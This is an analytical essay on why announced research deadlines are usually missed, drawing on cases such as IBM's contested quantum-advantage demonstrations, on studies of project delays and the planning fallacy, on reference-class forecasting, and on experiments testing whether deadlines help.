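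In October 1981, Japan's trade ministry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason, understand speech and translate between languages. In April 1982, it opened an institute in Tokyo to build the basis for them in ten years. Some early targets were precise, such as translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary at 90% accuracy, and hardware that performed at least 100 million steps of logical deduction a second. The project spent about $400 million.

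The institute built its parallel computers, and at its closing conference in June 1992 it presented the project as having achieved its technical aims. That claim was defensible for the hardware. But machines that could converse and translate had become a smaller part of the project, and by the end officials described all of it as basic research into parallel computing with logic. Industry had meanwhile moved to cheap general-purpose machines, and the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone. This is the clearest case in the table of a goal met in its reworded form. The rewording is understandable, because a team that learns in year four that speech is harder than it thought should change its plans.

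On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set off on a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize from DARPA. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got a little over seven miles before it became stuck. DARPA promptly announced a second race with twice the prize. On 8 October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

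Nineteen months is a short time to go from completing 5% of a course to completing all of it, but the teams already had sensors, maps and cars that worked. They lacked software that could combine these reliably, and each team learned from the first race where its own vehicle failed. DARPA also had an advantage over a laboratory that pursues a single design, because it needed only one team to succeed. If each of the 23 finalists in 2005 had had an independent 10% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one would finish was 1 − 0.9²³, or 91%. The teams' chances were not independent, since a washed-out road or a bad map would have hurt them all, but having many entrants still makes a large difference.

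Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told an audience in Oxford in July 2009 that building a human brain was not impossible and would take ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, for a programme worth up to €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its direction in 2014. A mediation committee agreed with much of their criticism, and new managers shifted the project towards brain atlases and computing tools. Markram's own group published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The ten years ended in July 2019 without a simulated human brain. The European project ended in 2023, long after its managers had stopped promising one.

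### IBM's quantum advantage

The only goal not yet due has the most detailed public record. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for some tasks they should need far fewer steps than ordinary ("classical") computers. IBM's *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025) sets two conditions for saying that a quantum computer has beaten a classical one, or shown "quantum advantage". Someone must be able to validate the output rigorously, and the quantum machine must be more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than classical computing alone. IBM predicted that by the end of 2026 the community would "coalesce around an agreement over the first demonstrations of quantum advantages".

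That is worded as a forecast, much like Simon and Newell's. It is in the table because IBM builds the machines and was spending heavily to make the forecast come true. IBM's *Scaling for quantum advantage and beyond* (November 2025) says that Jay Gambetta, who directs IBM Research, had made the date depend on quantum and classical computing experts working together. In the same post, IBM conceded that nobody had met both conditions yet.

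IBM deserves credit for handing the judging to outsiders. It and three partners launched a public tracker where anyone can post a quantum result or beat one with a classical computer. But IBM wrote no test for "agreement". It named no panel or vote and did not say how long a claim must survive.

IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* shows why it matters whether a claimed result survives later challenges. In October 2025 the startup BlueQubit reported that a quantum computer had taken about two hours to solve a problem for which it extrapolated a classical running time of 3.2 million years. By February new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in between a few seconds and an hour.

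On 30 July 2026, IBM announced three demonstrations with the University of Chicago and the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," Gambetta said in IBM's announcement with Chicago (2026).

The Chicago experiment is the strongest of the three. The team starts with a circuit of Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently, so they can measure how well the hardware runs it. Extra qubits act as error detectors, and the team discards every run in which one detects an error. They then make the circuit hard to simulate by inserting T gates, but only where these don't disturb the detectors. The measurement on the easy circuit therefore still gives a guarantee about the hard one. In *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims*, Ivezic (2026) reports that about 3.5 million runs yielded 2,051 usable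 samples in 16 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284. Fidelity measures how closely the state produced matches the intended one, and 1 is a perfect match.

Martiel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* that no classical computer can efficiently imitate such circuits in general if two mathematical conjectures hold. The argument is about what happens as circuits grow, so it didn't rule out a classical computer imitating this particular 70-qubit circuit, which proved possible.

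Manabe, Gu and Pan found the gap within weeks (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). Following 70 qubits forward in time can require 2⁷⁰ numbers, far too many to store. But IBM had arranged the qubits in a line, each interacting only with its neighbours. Manabe and colleagues swept along the line instead, keeping track of the history of the boundary between the qubits already processed and the rest. The circuit has 70 layers of gates, and neighbouring qubits interact only in every second layer, or 35 times. Each interaction adds one two-valued link across the boundary, so the sweep needs about 2³⁵ numbers, which fit in the memory of eight graphics processors. The T gates, which IBM included to make the problem hard, don't increase this number.

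Researchers used 256 processors to compute the exact probability of every output IBM had published, which took 37.3 minutes. This alone did not reproduce the experiment, because it checked the outputs rather than producing them. They projected that a sampling job matched to the hardware's fidelity would take 10.6 minutes, less than the quantum computer had taken. Their results also agreed with the fidelity that IBM had certified. The quantum computer had done what IBM said it had, but the claim failed because it also required that a classical machine could not keep up.

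IBM and its partners joined the ends of the line into a ring, which defeats the sweep, and posted a new experiment with 64 qubits. In the autumn, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reported in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that they had produced the same number of samples on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. Their fidelity was at least 0.908, compared with IBM's 0.349. They also beat an earlier 70-qubit experiment from the same programme, taking 21 minutes where the experimenters had estimated classical running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds.

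Their explanation is more worrying for IBM than the times are. A T gate can go only where the error detectors would miss a certain kind of fault, and good detectors leave few such places, mostly near the end of the circuit. Of the 314 T gates in the ring experiment, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers. Gates that late make the circuit only slightly harder to simulate classically. So in these circuits, the detectors that let IBM prove its result correct also helped others reproduce it classically. Qiu and colleagues say this is not a general law and give counterexamples.

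Within a week the experimenters posted another version, with 35 T gates in the first half of the circuit. Qiu and colleagues can't simulate that one, but its certified fidelity is 0.162, less than half that of the version it replaced.

Neither simulation paper affects the other two announcements, which made weaker claims. Qedma followed the magnetism of a simulated material with up to 74 qubits, at a scale where the classical methods it tried stopped giving reliable answers. It also checked some points of a 51-qubit run on another company's quantum computers, which work on a different physical principle, and the results agreed, which is good evidence against a fault peculiar to IBM's hardware. Algorithmiq studied how information spreads through a disordered system of 56 qubits and got answers within 0.03 of each other under five different noise conditions, but, as Ivezic points out, it has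 no bound on their error. IBM and Algorithmiq (2026) reported that no classical method had reliably covered the whole problem in eight months on the tracker. That is longer than the four months BlueQubit's claim lasted, though a better classical method could still solve the problem.

A separate claim has already been refuted. It was based on an IBM quantum processor simulating a standard model of electrons in materials in 166 seconds. *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models’* (2026) performed the simulation faster with a classical algorithm.

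Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, wrote on 12 November that the goal is "generally accepted as met" and that Gambetta had set a new one, industry impact by 2028. The claim of general acceptance is hard to reconcile with the two simulation papers. The physicist Hangleiter (2026) argues in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that it has, but bases this on a line of experiments that began in 2019, and first posted the paper four months before IBM's announcements. IBM can't easily cite this as support, since it says in its own account of the tracker that the earlier random-circuit experiments aren't valid examples of quantum advantage because nobody could verify them. Ivezic reports that Hangleiter is more modest about the Qedma and Algorithmiq results, saying that they seem hard to simulate.

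The deadline is 31 December, and until then the outcome is "not yet due". If IBM ends the year declaring that researchers have demonstrated quantum advantage while specialists are still challenging the demonstrations, the outcome should be labelled "met as reworded", because IBM's original test required others to agree, which is harder than IBM convincing itself. Specialists may still accept the latest Chicago circuit or the Qedma result, but only a few weeks remain, and they have repeatedly needed months to find the flaws in such demonstrations.

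### Counting the outcomes

Of the nine deadlines that have passed, none was met as stated. One was met in a reworded form, two were dropped, and six were missed. Researchers later reached three of the six missed goals: testing a vaccine candidate, getting a robot across the desert, and achieving ignition.

The success rate depends on which cases are counted. Adding Apollo makes it one in ten. Also counting DARPA's second race as a separate deadline makes it two in eleven, or 18%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 2% to 52%.

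The nine goals had a little over 70 years in total between announcement and due date, and none was met in that time. At 1% a year, the rate for mathematical conjectures, one would expect about 0.7 solutions, and the chance of none is about one half. Even at 4% a year, the chance of none would be 5% or 6%. The record is therefore consistent with announced dates having no effect on hard problems, but it doesn't rule out a rate several times higher than the one for conjectures.

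Apollo and the second desert race share two features that most of the failures lack: the people setting the date knew the goal was physically possible, and anyone watching could tell whether it had been reached. The first looks more important. A licensed AIDS vaccine would have been about as easy to recognize as a Moon landing, but that did not bring it any closer. A clear test does prevent disputes afterwards, which is why nobody argues about the result of the desert race. Without one, people will probably argue about whether IBM met its deadline.

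Funding predicts whether a deadline will be met less well than one might expect. It helps most when researchers already know what to spend it on. Apollo needed a great deal of money, but a large increase in funding for Alzheimer's research led to two drugs with modest benefits, while DARPA's prizes for both races came to $3 million (the teams and their sponsors spent more).

Apollo benefited from a single decision-maker because thousands of parts had to fit together, and George Mueller could order a change in how engineers tested all of them. No director of cancer research could control biology in the same way. The desert race succeeded instead with many teams trying different approaches and one organiser timing them.

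The National Ignition Facility does not fit any simple rule about which deadlines are met. It had established physics, a clear test of success, billions of dollars and one laboratory in charge, yet it reached its goal ten years late. Even when the equations are known, a machine may not behave as they predict if its tolerances are a fraction of a hair's width. Apollo's engineers had a more forgiving problem, and they could test rockets and spacecraft step by step before attempting a Moon landing.

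Forecasters should not use any of these counts as a base rate for a new deadline. The cases were chosen because they are famous, and fame depends partly on the outcome. Suppose that researchers meet 40 of 100 announced deadlines. If people remember half of the failures, because they are embarrassing, but only a tenth of the successes, the remembered list has 30 failures and 4 successes, a success rate of 12%. If they instead remember half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, the list has 20 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 77%. The confidence interval above doesn't account for this bias because it assumes a random sample.

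It is unclear whether this list overrepresents failures or successes, since both the failed promises about cancer and the Moon landing make good stories. Adding the Human Genome Project and the COVID-19 vaccines would raise the share of successes, while searching old budget requests would probably turn up dozens of forgotten failures. The cases also overlap, with two about cancer and two about AIDS vaccines, so the nine deadlines provide fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence.

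## Why announced dates are usually too early, and by how much

Researchers avoid much of the bias in a list of famous deadlines by starting from a full list of projects. In most studies that do this, projects took 15% to 50% longer than planned. But nearly all were engineering projects, and estimates were worse for the more ambitious ones.

### Delays in large samples

Peck and Scherer wrote detailed histories of twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial products for *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962). They noticed that weapons programmes that ran later tended to exceed their budgets by more. Williamson cites an estimate of 0.57 for the correlation between delay and cost overrun. Cost overruns are therefore a rough guide to delays where nobody recorded the dates, but they account for only about a third of the variation in delays.

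Marshall and Meckling's 1962 RAND study, *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, compared early estimates of when ten American military systems would enter service with the actual dates. All ten were late, by two years on average and five at worst. The average system took 1.5 times as long as planned, with a range from 1.1 to 2.5. The true delays were probably longer, because Marshall and Meckling chose dates that made the errors as small as they reasonably could.

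They chose to study only the stage after basic research, when engineers turn ideas that have already worked in experiments into useful equipment. This included designing a new jet aircraft, for example, but not inventing the jet engine. Even within that stage, estimates were worse for more ambitious projects. *Overruns and Errors in Estimating Development Cost, Time, and Outcome* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) reports that in RAND's studies, equipment needing a small technical advance cost 1.3 times the estimate to produce, and equipment needing a large one cost 4.2 times the estimate.

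Military programmes seemed to slip less in the 1960s than in the 1950s, probably more because they attempted easier things than because the military had become much better at estimating. In *System Acquisition Strategies*, Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971) found an average slip of about 15% across 24 systems from the 1960s. Experts rated the technical advance each programme attempted on a scale from 1 to 20, and the average fell from 12.2 in the 1950s to 8.9 in the 1960s. For programmes of similar length and difficulty, cost overruns did not differ significantly between the two decades.

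*Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) has the largest military sample, with more than 200 American programmes begun since the early 1960s. Programmes took 31% longer than planned on average, but the median overrun was 15%, because a few ran extremely late. Adding 15% to every schedule will therefore work well for the typical programme but greatly underestimate the longest delays. Among completed programmes, Dwyer found no sign that delays had grown or shrunk over the decades.

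Industrial laboratory projects are closer to research, because some of them fail for technical reasons. Meadows and Marquis studied 144 projects in five laboratories in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (1968), though they recorded costs rather than delays. In one chemical laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within the original estimate, and a quarter cost more than 2.4 times as much. Projects suggested by customers cost 1.27 times the estimate on average, while those suggested by the laboratory's own staff cost 2.20 times. Meadows and Marquis thought customers mostly asked for changes to existing products, while scientists proposed harder problems.

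The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled the broadest collection of data on large projects, covering more than 16,000, from railways to Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule. In a study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that construction took on average 44% longer than planned. Dams differ greatly from open research problems, since engineers have already built thousands of them.

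Small projects run late too. Mollick (2014), in *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, followed design and technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet. Of 381 projects with clear outcomes, 14 had issued refunds or stopped answering their backers. Only 25% of products arrived on time, and 33% still had not arrived when Mollick stopped counting in July 2012. Late projects were 2.4 months behind on average, and that figure was bound to rise because many were unfinished.

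Mollick's later survey of 47,188 backers, *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, estimated that 9% of funded projects never deliver. It also found that 65% of rewards arrived "on time", according to AVC's *The Kickstarter Fulfillment Report*, a blog post by an investor in Kickstarter. Project type doesn't easily explain the gap between 25% and 65%, because Mollick's earlier study found a rate close to the lower figure, 23%, in categories such as film, food and theatre. Backers probably judge lateness more leniently than a researcher who compares each delivery with a written date.

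| Projects | Number | Delay | Closeness to open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons, 1950s | 10 | 50% on average | New designs using tested ideas |
| US weapons, 1960s | 24 or fewer | 15% on average | The same, with smaller advances |
| US weapons since the 1960s | Over 200 | 31% on average, median 15% | Mixed, including upgrades of existing systems |
| Large dams | 245 | 44% on average | Very distant |
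| Kickstarter products | 381 | 2.4 months so far, among late projects | Distant, mostly design and manufacturing |

None of these samples is made up of problems that nobody knew how to solve. The averages for the 1950s weapons and the dams also leave out abandoned projects, since a project that never finishes has no delay to measure. These figures are therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best guess for research deadlines. Fusion ignition, for example, took about two and a half times as long as its planners allowed, the same ratio as the worst of Marshall and Meckling's ten systems.

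### Dated predictions about AI

The best-known collection of dates for an unsolved research problem consists of forecasts rather than deadlines. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', which many people took as evidence that expertise was useless for predicting AI's arrival.

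That second finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, including whether it rested on expert authority. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* notes that 62 predictions were marked as resting on expert authority, the same as the number of experts in the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, so their paper doesn't show whether experts predict better.

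The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column. People often joke that twenty years is close enough to attract interest and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. But honest forecasting could also produce the cluster. If a problem has a steady 3.5% chance of being solved each year, it has an even chance of being solved within about 20 years, so an honest forecaster would name a date 20 years ahead every year until someone solved it.

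It is too soon to say how early these predictions were, because at least half of them are not yet due. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version with 65 predictions, and their median date is still 2030.

### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. They argued that people estimate how long a project will take by imagining its steps, and neglect how long similar projects took. Kahneman later called imagining the steps the inside view, and looking at similar projects the outside view. The imagined steps may all be reasonable, but a plan usually includes few of the many possible causes of delay. If a project has ten steps in a row and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

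Kahneman had made this mistake himself. In the 1970s he worked with a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making, and its members estimated they needed about two more years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert had also just estimated around two years, but recalled that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

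Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the effect in 1994. They asked 37 psychology students, who were finishing their undergraduate theses, when they would be done.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Estimate if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Estimate if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The students took 1.6 times as long to finish their theses as their best guess, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their worst-case estimates were a week too short on average. A thesis is closer to engineering than to an open problem, because thousands of students finish one every year. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own work even when no grant or contract depends on their estimate.

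In other experiments in the same paper, people predicting how long someone else would take gave later dates. Outsiders are less absorbed in a project's plan, though they may know less about the project.

### Strategic optimism

People also name early dates to win money, staff and attention. Marshall and Meckling describe this incentive in military contracting. Contractors wanted the armed services to accept their proposals, and the services wanted support from the Department of Defense and Congress. Contracts usually covered a company's costs whatever they were, so companies lost little by being too optimistic. The penalties for equipment that performed badly were more serious, so a programme in trouble usually ran late or over budget before its equipment's performance suffered.

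A research laboratory can also gain by announcing a date that is too early. Suppose that promising a result in five years instead of eight raises its chance of winning a $100 million grant from 30% to 50%. The earlier date is then worth $20 million on average. Missing it may damage the laboratory's reputation, but only five years later, when its director may have moved on. Honest laboratories are also at a disadvantage if funders assume that everyone understates the time they need. Funders who multiply every estimate by 1.5 will read an honest eight years as twelve.

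Dwyer found that American weapons programmes had smaller delays if they began when the Secretary of Defense's office kept strong central control. Dwyer attributes this to the office restraining the armed services' habit of "selling" programmes with optimistic schedules. The periods also differed in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The Kickstarter evidence, by contrast, suggests that deliberate exaggeration doesn't explain all of the delay, although founders have a strong incentive to exaggerate. They receive the money before they deliver and have no clear legal duty to be on time. Mollick found that projects that raised ten times their goal were about half as likely to deliver at any given time as those that just reached it. Founders had set their dates before they knew how much they would raise, so exaggeration can't easily explain the extra delay. In interviews with the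 fifty best-funded projects of 2012, founders blamed manufacturing, shipping and certification. They would probably have done so whatever the cause, but these explanations are plausible for a workshop that expected 200 orders and received 2,000.

Flyvbjerg puts more weight on deliberate exaggeration, at least for costs. Downsizing Government's *Federal Government Cost Overruns* quotes his argument that the errors in large public projects are "too consistent and too one-sided" to be honest mistakes. He reasons that honest errors should fall on both sides, and that professional forecasters should learn from decades of them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because honest estimates can also err almost always in one direction.

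### Selection without any bias

Suppose ten teams are working on a problem that will take ten years, and each makes an honest estimate of how long it will take. The estimates are as likely to be too long as too short, and their typical error is a factor of two, so about two-thirds of them fall between 5 and 20 years. Only the team with the shortest estimate announces it, because the other nine estimates aren't exciting enough to publicize.

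If the teams' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the lowest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle. For a problem that will take 10 years, the shortest estimate is therefore typically 10 / 2¹·⁵⁴, or about 3.4 years. The public hears this estimate, which is too short by a factor of almost three, even though no team is biased or dishonest.

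The announced date is also nearly always too early. It is too late only if all ten teams overestimate, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Marshall and Meckling wondered why so much of the error in military estimates was bias rather than random scatter. Selection may be part of the explanation, because buyers tend to approve the proposals that look quickest and cheapest.

The effect grows with the number of teams and with their uncertainty. The table shows the typical announced wait for the same ten-year problem.

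| Number of teams | Typical error a factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Selection should matter more for open research than for dams, because engineers can estimate a dam fairly well, while experts' estimates for an unsolved problem may easily differ by a factor of three.

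The example's assumption that the teams make independent errors is too strong, because they read the same papers and share the same hopes. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the shortest estimate is typically 4.7 years rather than 3.4. The example also assumes that every team would need ten years, but the team with the shortest estimate may have a better method. If half of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences between teams, the announcing team would still estimate 3.4 years but would typically need 5.9, making its date too early by a factor of 1.7.

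The same bias arises within a single organisation that has ten unsolved problems and announces a date for the one that looks closest to a solution. Checking that the estimators are honest and competent doesn't remove it. Asking the teams that did not announce anything helps more.

In early predictions about AI, people who volunteered a date in public were more optimistic than people who had to be asked. Most of the known public predictions from before 1980 named dates that have since passed. But when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

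### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting is the usual correction for dates that are too early. The forecaster collects similar finished projects instead of estimating how long each step will take, then divides each project's actual time by its planned time and applies the range of ratios to the new plan.

For Marshall and Meckling's ten systems, the ratios of actual to planned time were 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. If a similar new system has a four-year plan, the median ratio of 1.5 gives even odds of finishing within six years. Eight of the ten finished within 1.6 times their plan, so allowing 6.4 years gives an 80% chance. At the worst ratio, the system would take ten years. None of the ten was on time, so Laplace's rule gives the new system a 1 in 12 chance of meeting its own date.

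Some evidence suggests that the method works. In one of Buehler, Griffin and Ross's experiments, students who had to connect their past assignments with the present one predicted later finish dates and, on average, no longer underestimated how long the work would take. Recalling past assignments was not enough on its own. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with standard project-management techniques on completed projects, mostly in construction, and found it more accurate for both time and cost.

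Dwyer cites a study by David Tate of weapons programmes begun after 1997. Tate measured how much shorter each schedule was than the average for past systems of the same type, and found that more optimistic schedules tended to slip more. Part of that link is arithmetic, because the same completion date is a larger percentage overrun when the original estimate is shorter. The finding is still a reason to distrust a team that promises, without good grounds, to beat the average for its field.

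Correcting the average error does not make individual forecasts accurate. Meadows and Marquis fitted the best straight-line correction to the cost estimates of technically successful projects in two chemical laboratories. Even in the laboratory where it fit better, the correction explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs, although it was tested on the same projects used to fit it. Similarly, a forecaster who multiplies every announced timeline by 1.5 may remove the average error and still be years off on most projects.

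The harder problem for research deadlines is finding the right reference class. If a laboratory says it will solve an open problem in three years, applying the military average gives 4.5 years. If the laboratory was the most optimistic of ten equally good teams, the selection example gives almost nine. If the closest comparison is a famous mathematical conjecture with a 1% chance of being solved each year, the announced date hardly matters, and the chance of a solution reaches 50% only after 69 years. There is no formula for choosing between these estimates. It helps most to ask how much of the solution already exists, because ratios from engineering apply only when the remaining work is engineering.

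Whatever the class, it has to include projects that never finished, like 40% of the textbook teams that Kahneman's colleague remembered.

### Stretch goals

Some people who set early dates would say that none of this applies to them because their dates are stretch goals, which they expect to miss fairly often. This is a fair reason not to treat every missed date as a mistake, since a team that always meets its stretch goals is choosing dates that are too late.

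A stretch goal can still be informative if a forecaster reads it as an early quantile of the setter's own distribution over completion dates. If the goal is the 20% quantile, for example, the setter believes there is a 20% chance of finishing by that date and an 80% chance of finishing later or never. The median, or 50% quantile, is usually more useful to someone planning around the result.

Converting one into the other requires an assumption about the work. If the work is mostly a known series of steps, uncertainty by a factor of two is a reasonable starting point. If it needs a new idea, a constant hazard rate is a better assumption and gives a much longer wait. The table applies both assumptions to a stretch goal two years away.

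| Setter's chance of meeting the date | Median if the steps are known | Median if it needs a new idea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 30% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 13.2 |

For the second row, a 30% chance within two years means a hazard rate of −ln(0.7) / 2, or 17.8% a year, and a half-life of 0.693 / 0.178, or 3.9 years.

These figures are based only on the setter's beliefs, which may still be too optimistic. In a 1995 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. A forecaster should therefore convert a stretch goal into a median and then correct that median for optimism.

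Whoever sets a deadline also has to state in advance how likely they are to meet it. Otherwise, they can miss it and call it a stretch goal. A general warning of possible failure, such as the one Sam Altman gave for OpenAI's research goals, isn't enough, because it is as true of a project with a 90% chance of success as of one with a 5% chance.

If those who set goals state the probability of meeting them, outsiders can eventually check their judgment. A laboratory that gives ten independent goals a 50% chance each and meets at most one was almost certainly overconfident, because a result that poor would have only about a 1% chance if its estimates were right. If it had given each goal a 20% chance, the same result would have a 38% chance and would be very weak evidence of overconfidence.

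## Whether a deadline makes the solution come sooner

People who set stretch goals think an early date gets the work finished sooner than a realistic one would. If they are right, a date can be worth announcing even when it is a poor forecast. For this to be true of an unsolved problem, the deadline would have to raise the hazard rate, which is the chance of a solution in a given period if none has been found before then.

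A deadline can most easily bring a solution sooner by attracting money, as Kennedy's date did for Apollo. A date also helps teams that depend on one another, because a group building an instrument can plan around the month another group will need it. Anthropic has used public dates partly for this purpose. A date may also stop researchers from putting off tedious work.

A deadline can also delay the solution. Suppose a laboratory can choose between a quick method that takes four years and has a 30% chance of working, and a slow one that takes six years and has an 80% chance. If it has promised a result in four years, it will pick the quick method, because only that method can finish in time. There is a 70% chance that the quick method fails and the laboratory starts on the slow one four years late. Researchers in a hurry may also skip checks or neglect other work that would have mattered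 more.

Funding and deadlines usually come together, so it is hard to tell from past projects what effect the deadline alone had. Experimenters can separate the two effects by paying everyone the same and varying only the deadline.

### Experiments on deadlines

For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence that deadlines work was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), which its journal has now retracted. The paper reported two main experiments. In the first, 99 professionals on an executive course at MIT each had to write three short papers. One section of the class was given evenly spaced deadlines and the other chose its own, with a 1% penalty for each day late. Average grades were about three points higher in the section with imposed deadlines. In the second experiment, 60 people had three weeks to find 100 planted errors in each of three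 meaningless texts. They earned 10 cents an error and lost a dollar for each day late. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly did best, followed by those who set their own and then those with one deadline at the end.

In August 2026, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson analyzed the proofreading results in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, published on Data Colada, a blog where they investigate suspicious data. People with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, and those with a single deadline only 71. Measured in standard deviations, that gap is bigger than the height difference between men and women. In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 participants had exactly the same scores on all three texts as another participant. People who did well on one text were also hardly more likely to do well on the next, which is very strange for three nearly identical tasks.

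Their second post, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), covers the class at MIT. In the section where students chose their own deadlines, 13 of the 49 final grades don't match the formula that produced all the others, and 12 of those differ in favour of the paper's argument. The gap between the two sections remains when the original formula is applied to everyone. But two sections of a class can differ for many reasons, and nobody can confirm that the rest of the data is reliable.

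Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, accepted that "much or all" of it is false and asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did on 2 September. Ariely said that the data can't be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Forecasters should give the paper no weight and be wary of the many books and articles that relied on it.

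A failed attempt to repeat the proofreading experiment started the investigation. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, recruited 124 participants and doubled the pay. Imposed weekly deadlines made no measurable difference to the errors people found, the days they were late or the money they earned. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier gave the same result. With samples this size, the results make a big benefit very unlikely but don't rule out a modest one, because a comparison between two groups of 41 people will usually miss any effect much below 0.6 standard deviations.

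Two other experiments had already suggested that deadlines can do harm. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, gave 197 students two weeks to alphabetize three long lists of words, at $15 a list. Students with only a final deadline completed 47.0% of the lists. Those with three evenly spaced deadlines completed 40.6%, and those who could set their own completed 36.8%. Only the difference between 47.0% and 36.8% is statistically significant. In a version with a single list, students who could set an earlier deadline did slightly better than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

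In the group with imposed deadlines, completions jumped just before each one. By the deadlines for the first two lists, this group had caught up with or overtaken the students who had only a final date, but those students kept finishing lists afterwards and ended up ahead. The imposed deadlines made students do some of the work earlier, but many started late, made a sorting mistake and had no time to try again. Students who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next. Bisin and Hyndman blame overconfidence, which makes this a small-scale case of the planning fallacy.

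Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, offered 74 students $95 to spend 75 hours studying in a library over five weeks. About half the students also had interim deadlines. They had to reach 12 hours by the end of the first week, 24 by the end of the second, and so on, or lose the whole payment. Only 15 of the 38 students with interim deadlines finished, compared with 22 of the 36 without them. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The published version, *Field and online experiments on self-control* (2011), also reports that interim deadlines lowered completion.

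Burger and his colleagues then found that 14 of the 36 students without weekly requirements (39%) would have met them anyway, almost exactly the success rate of the students who had to meet them. The requirements therefore seem to have done little to make people study earlier. They mostly disqualified students who would have caught up later, and may have discouraged some from starting at all, since nine of the 38 students with requirements never logged an hour.

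Sorting words and sitting in a library need no new ideas, so deadlines should help more with these tasks than with research. The results are therefore some evidence against the view that deadlines work mainly by stopping researchers from procrastinating. But everyone in these experiments had a final date, including the groups "without deadlines". The experiments tested whether adding milestones to a deadline helps, and none compared having a deadline with having none.

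The penalties were also harsher than in most research. A student who sorted a list an hour late earned nothing for it, but a laboratory can still solve its problem a year late if its funders haven't closed the project. Because the students worked alone, their results can't show whether a deadline helps an organisation raise money, hire people or get its departments to cooperate.

The new experiment did replicate the retracted paper's finding that people want deadlines. About nine in ten participants who could set their own deadlines did so, though this reduced their flexibility and brought no measurable benefit. A laboratory's enthusiasm for deadlines is therefore poor evidence that deadlines speed up its work.

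### Deadlines for drug reviews

Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide on most applications within a fixed time. In 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months. Reviewing these applications requires professionals to make difficult scientific judgments, so it is closer to research than sorting words is.

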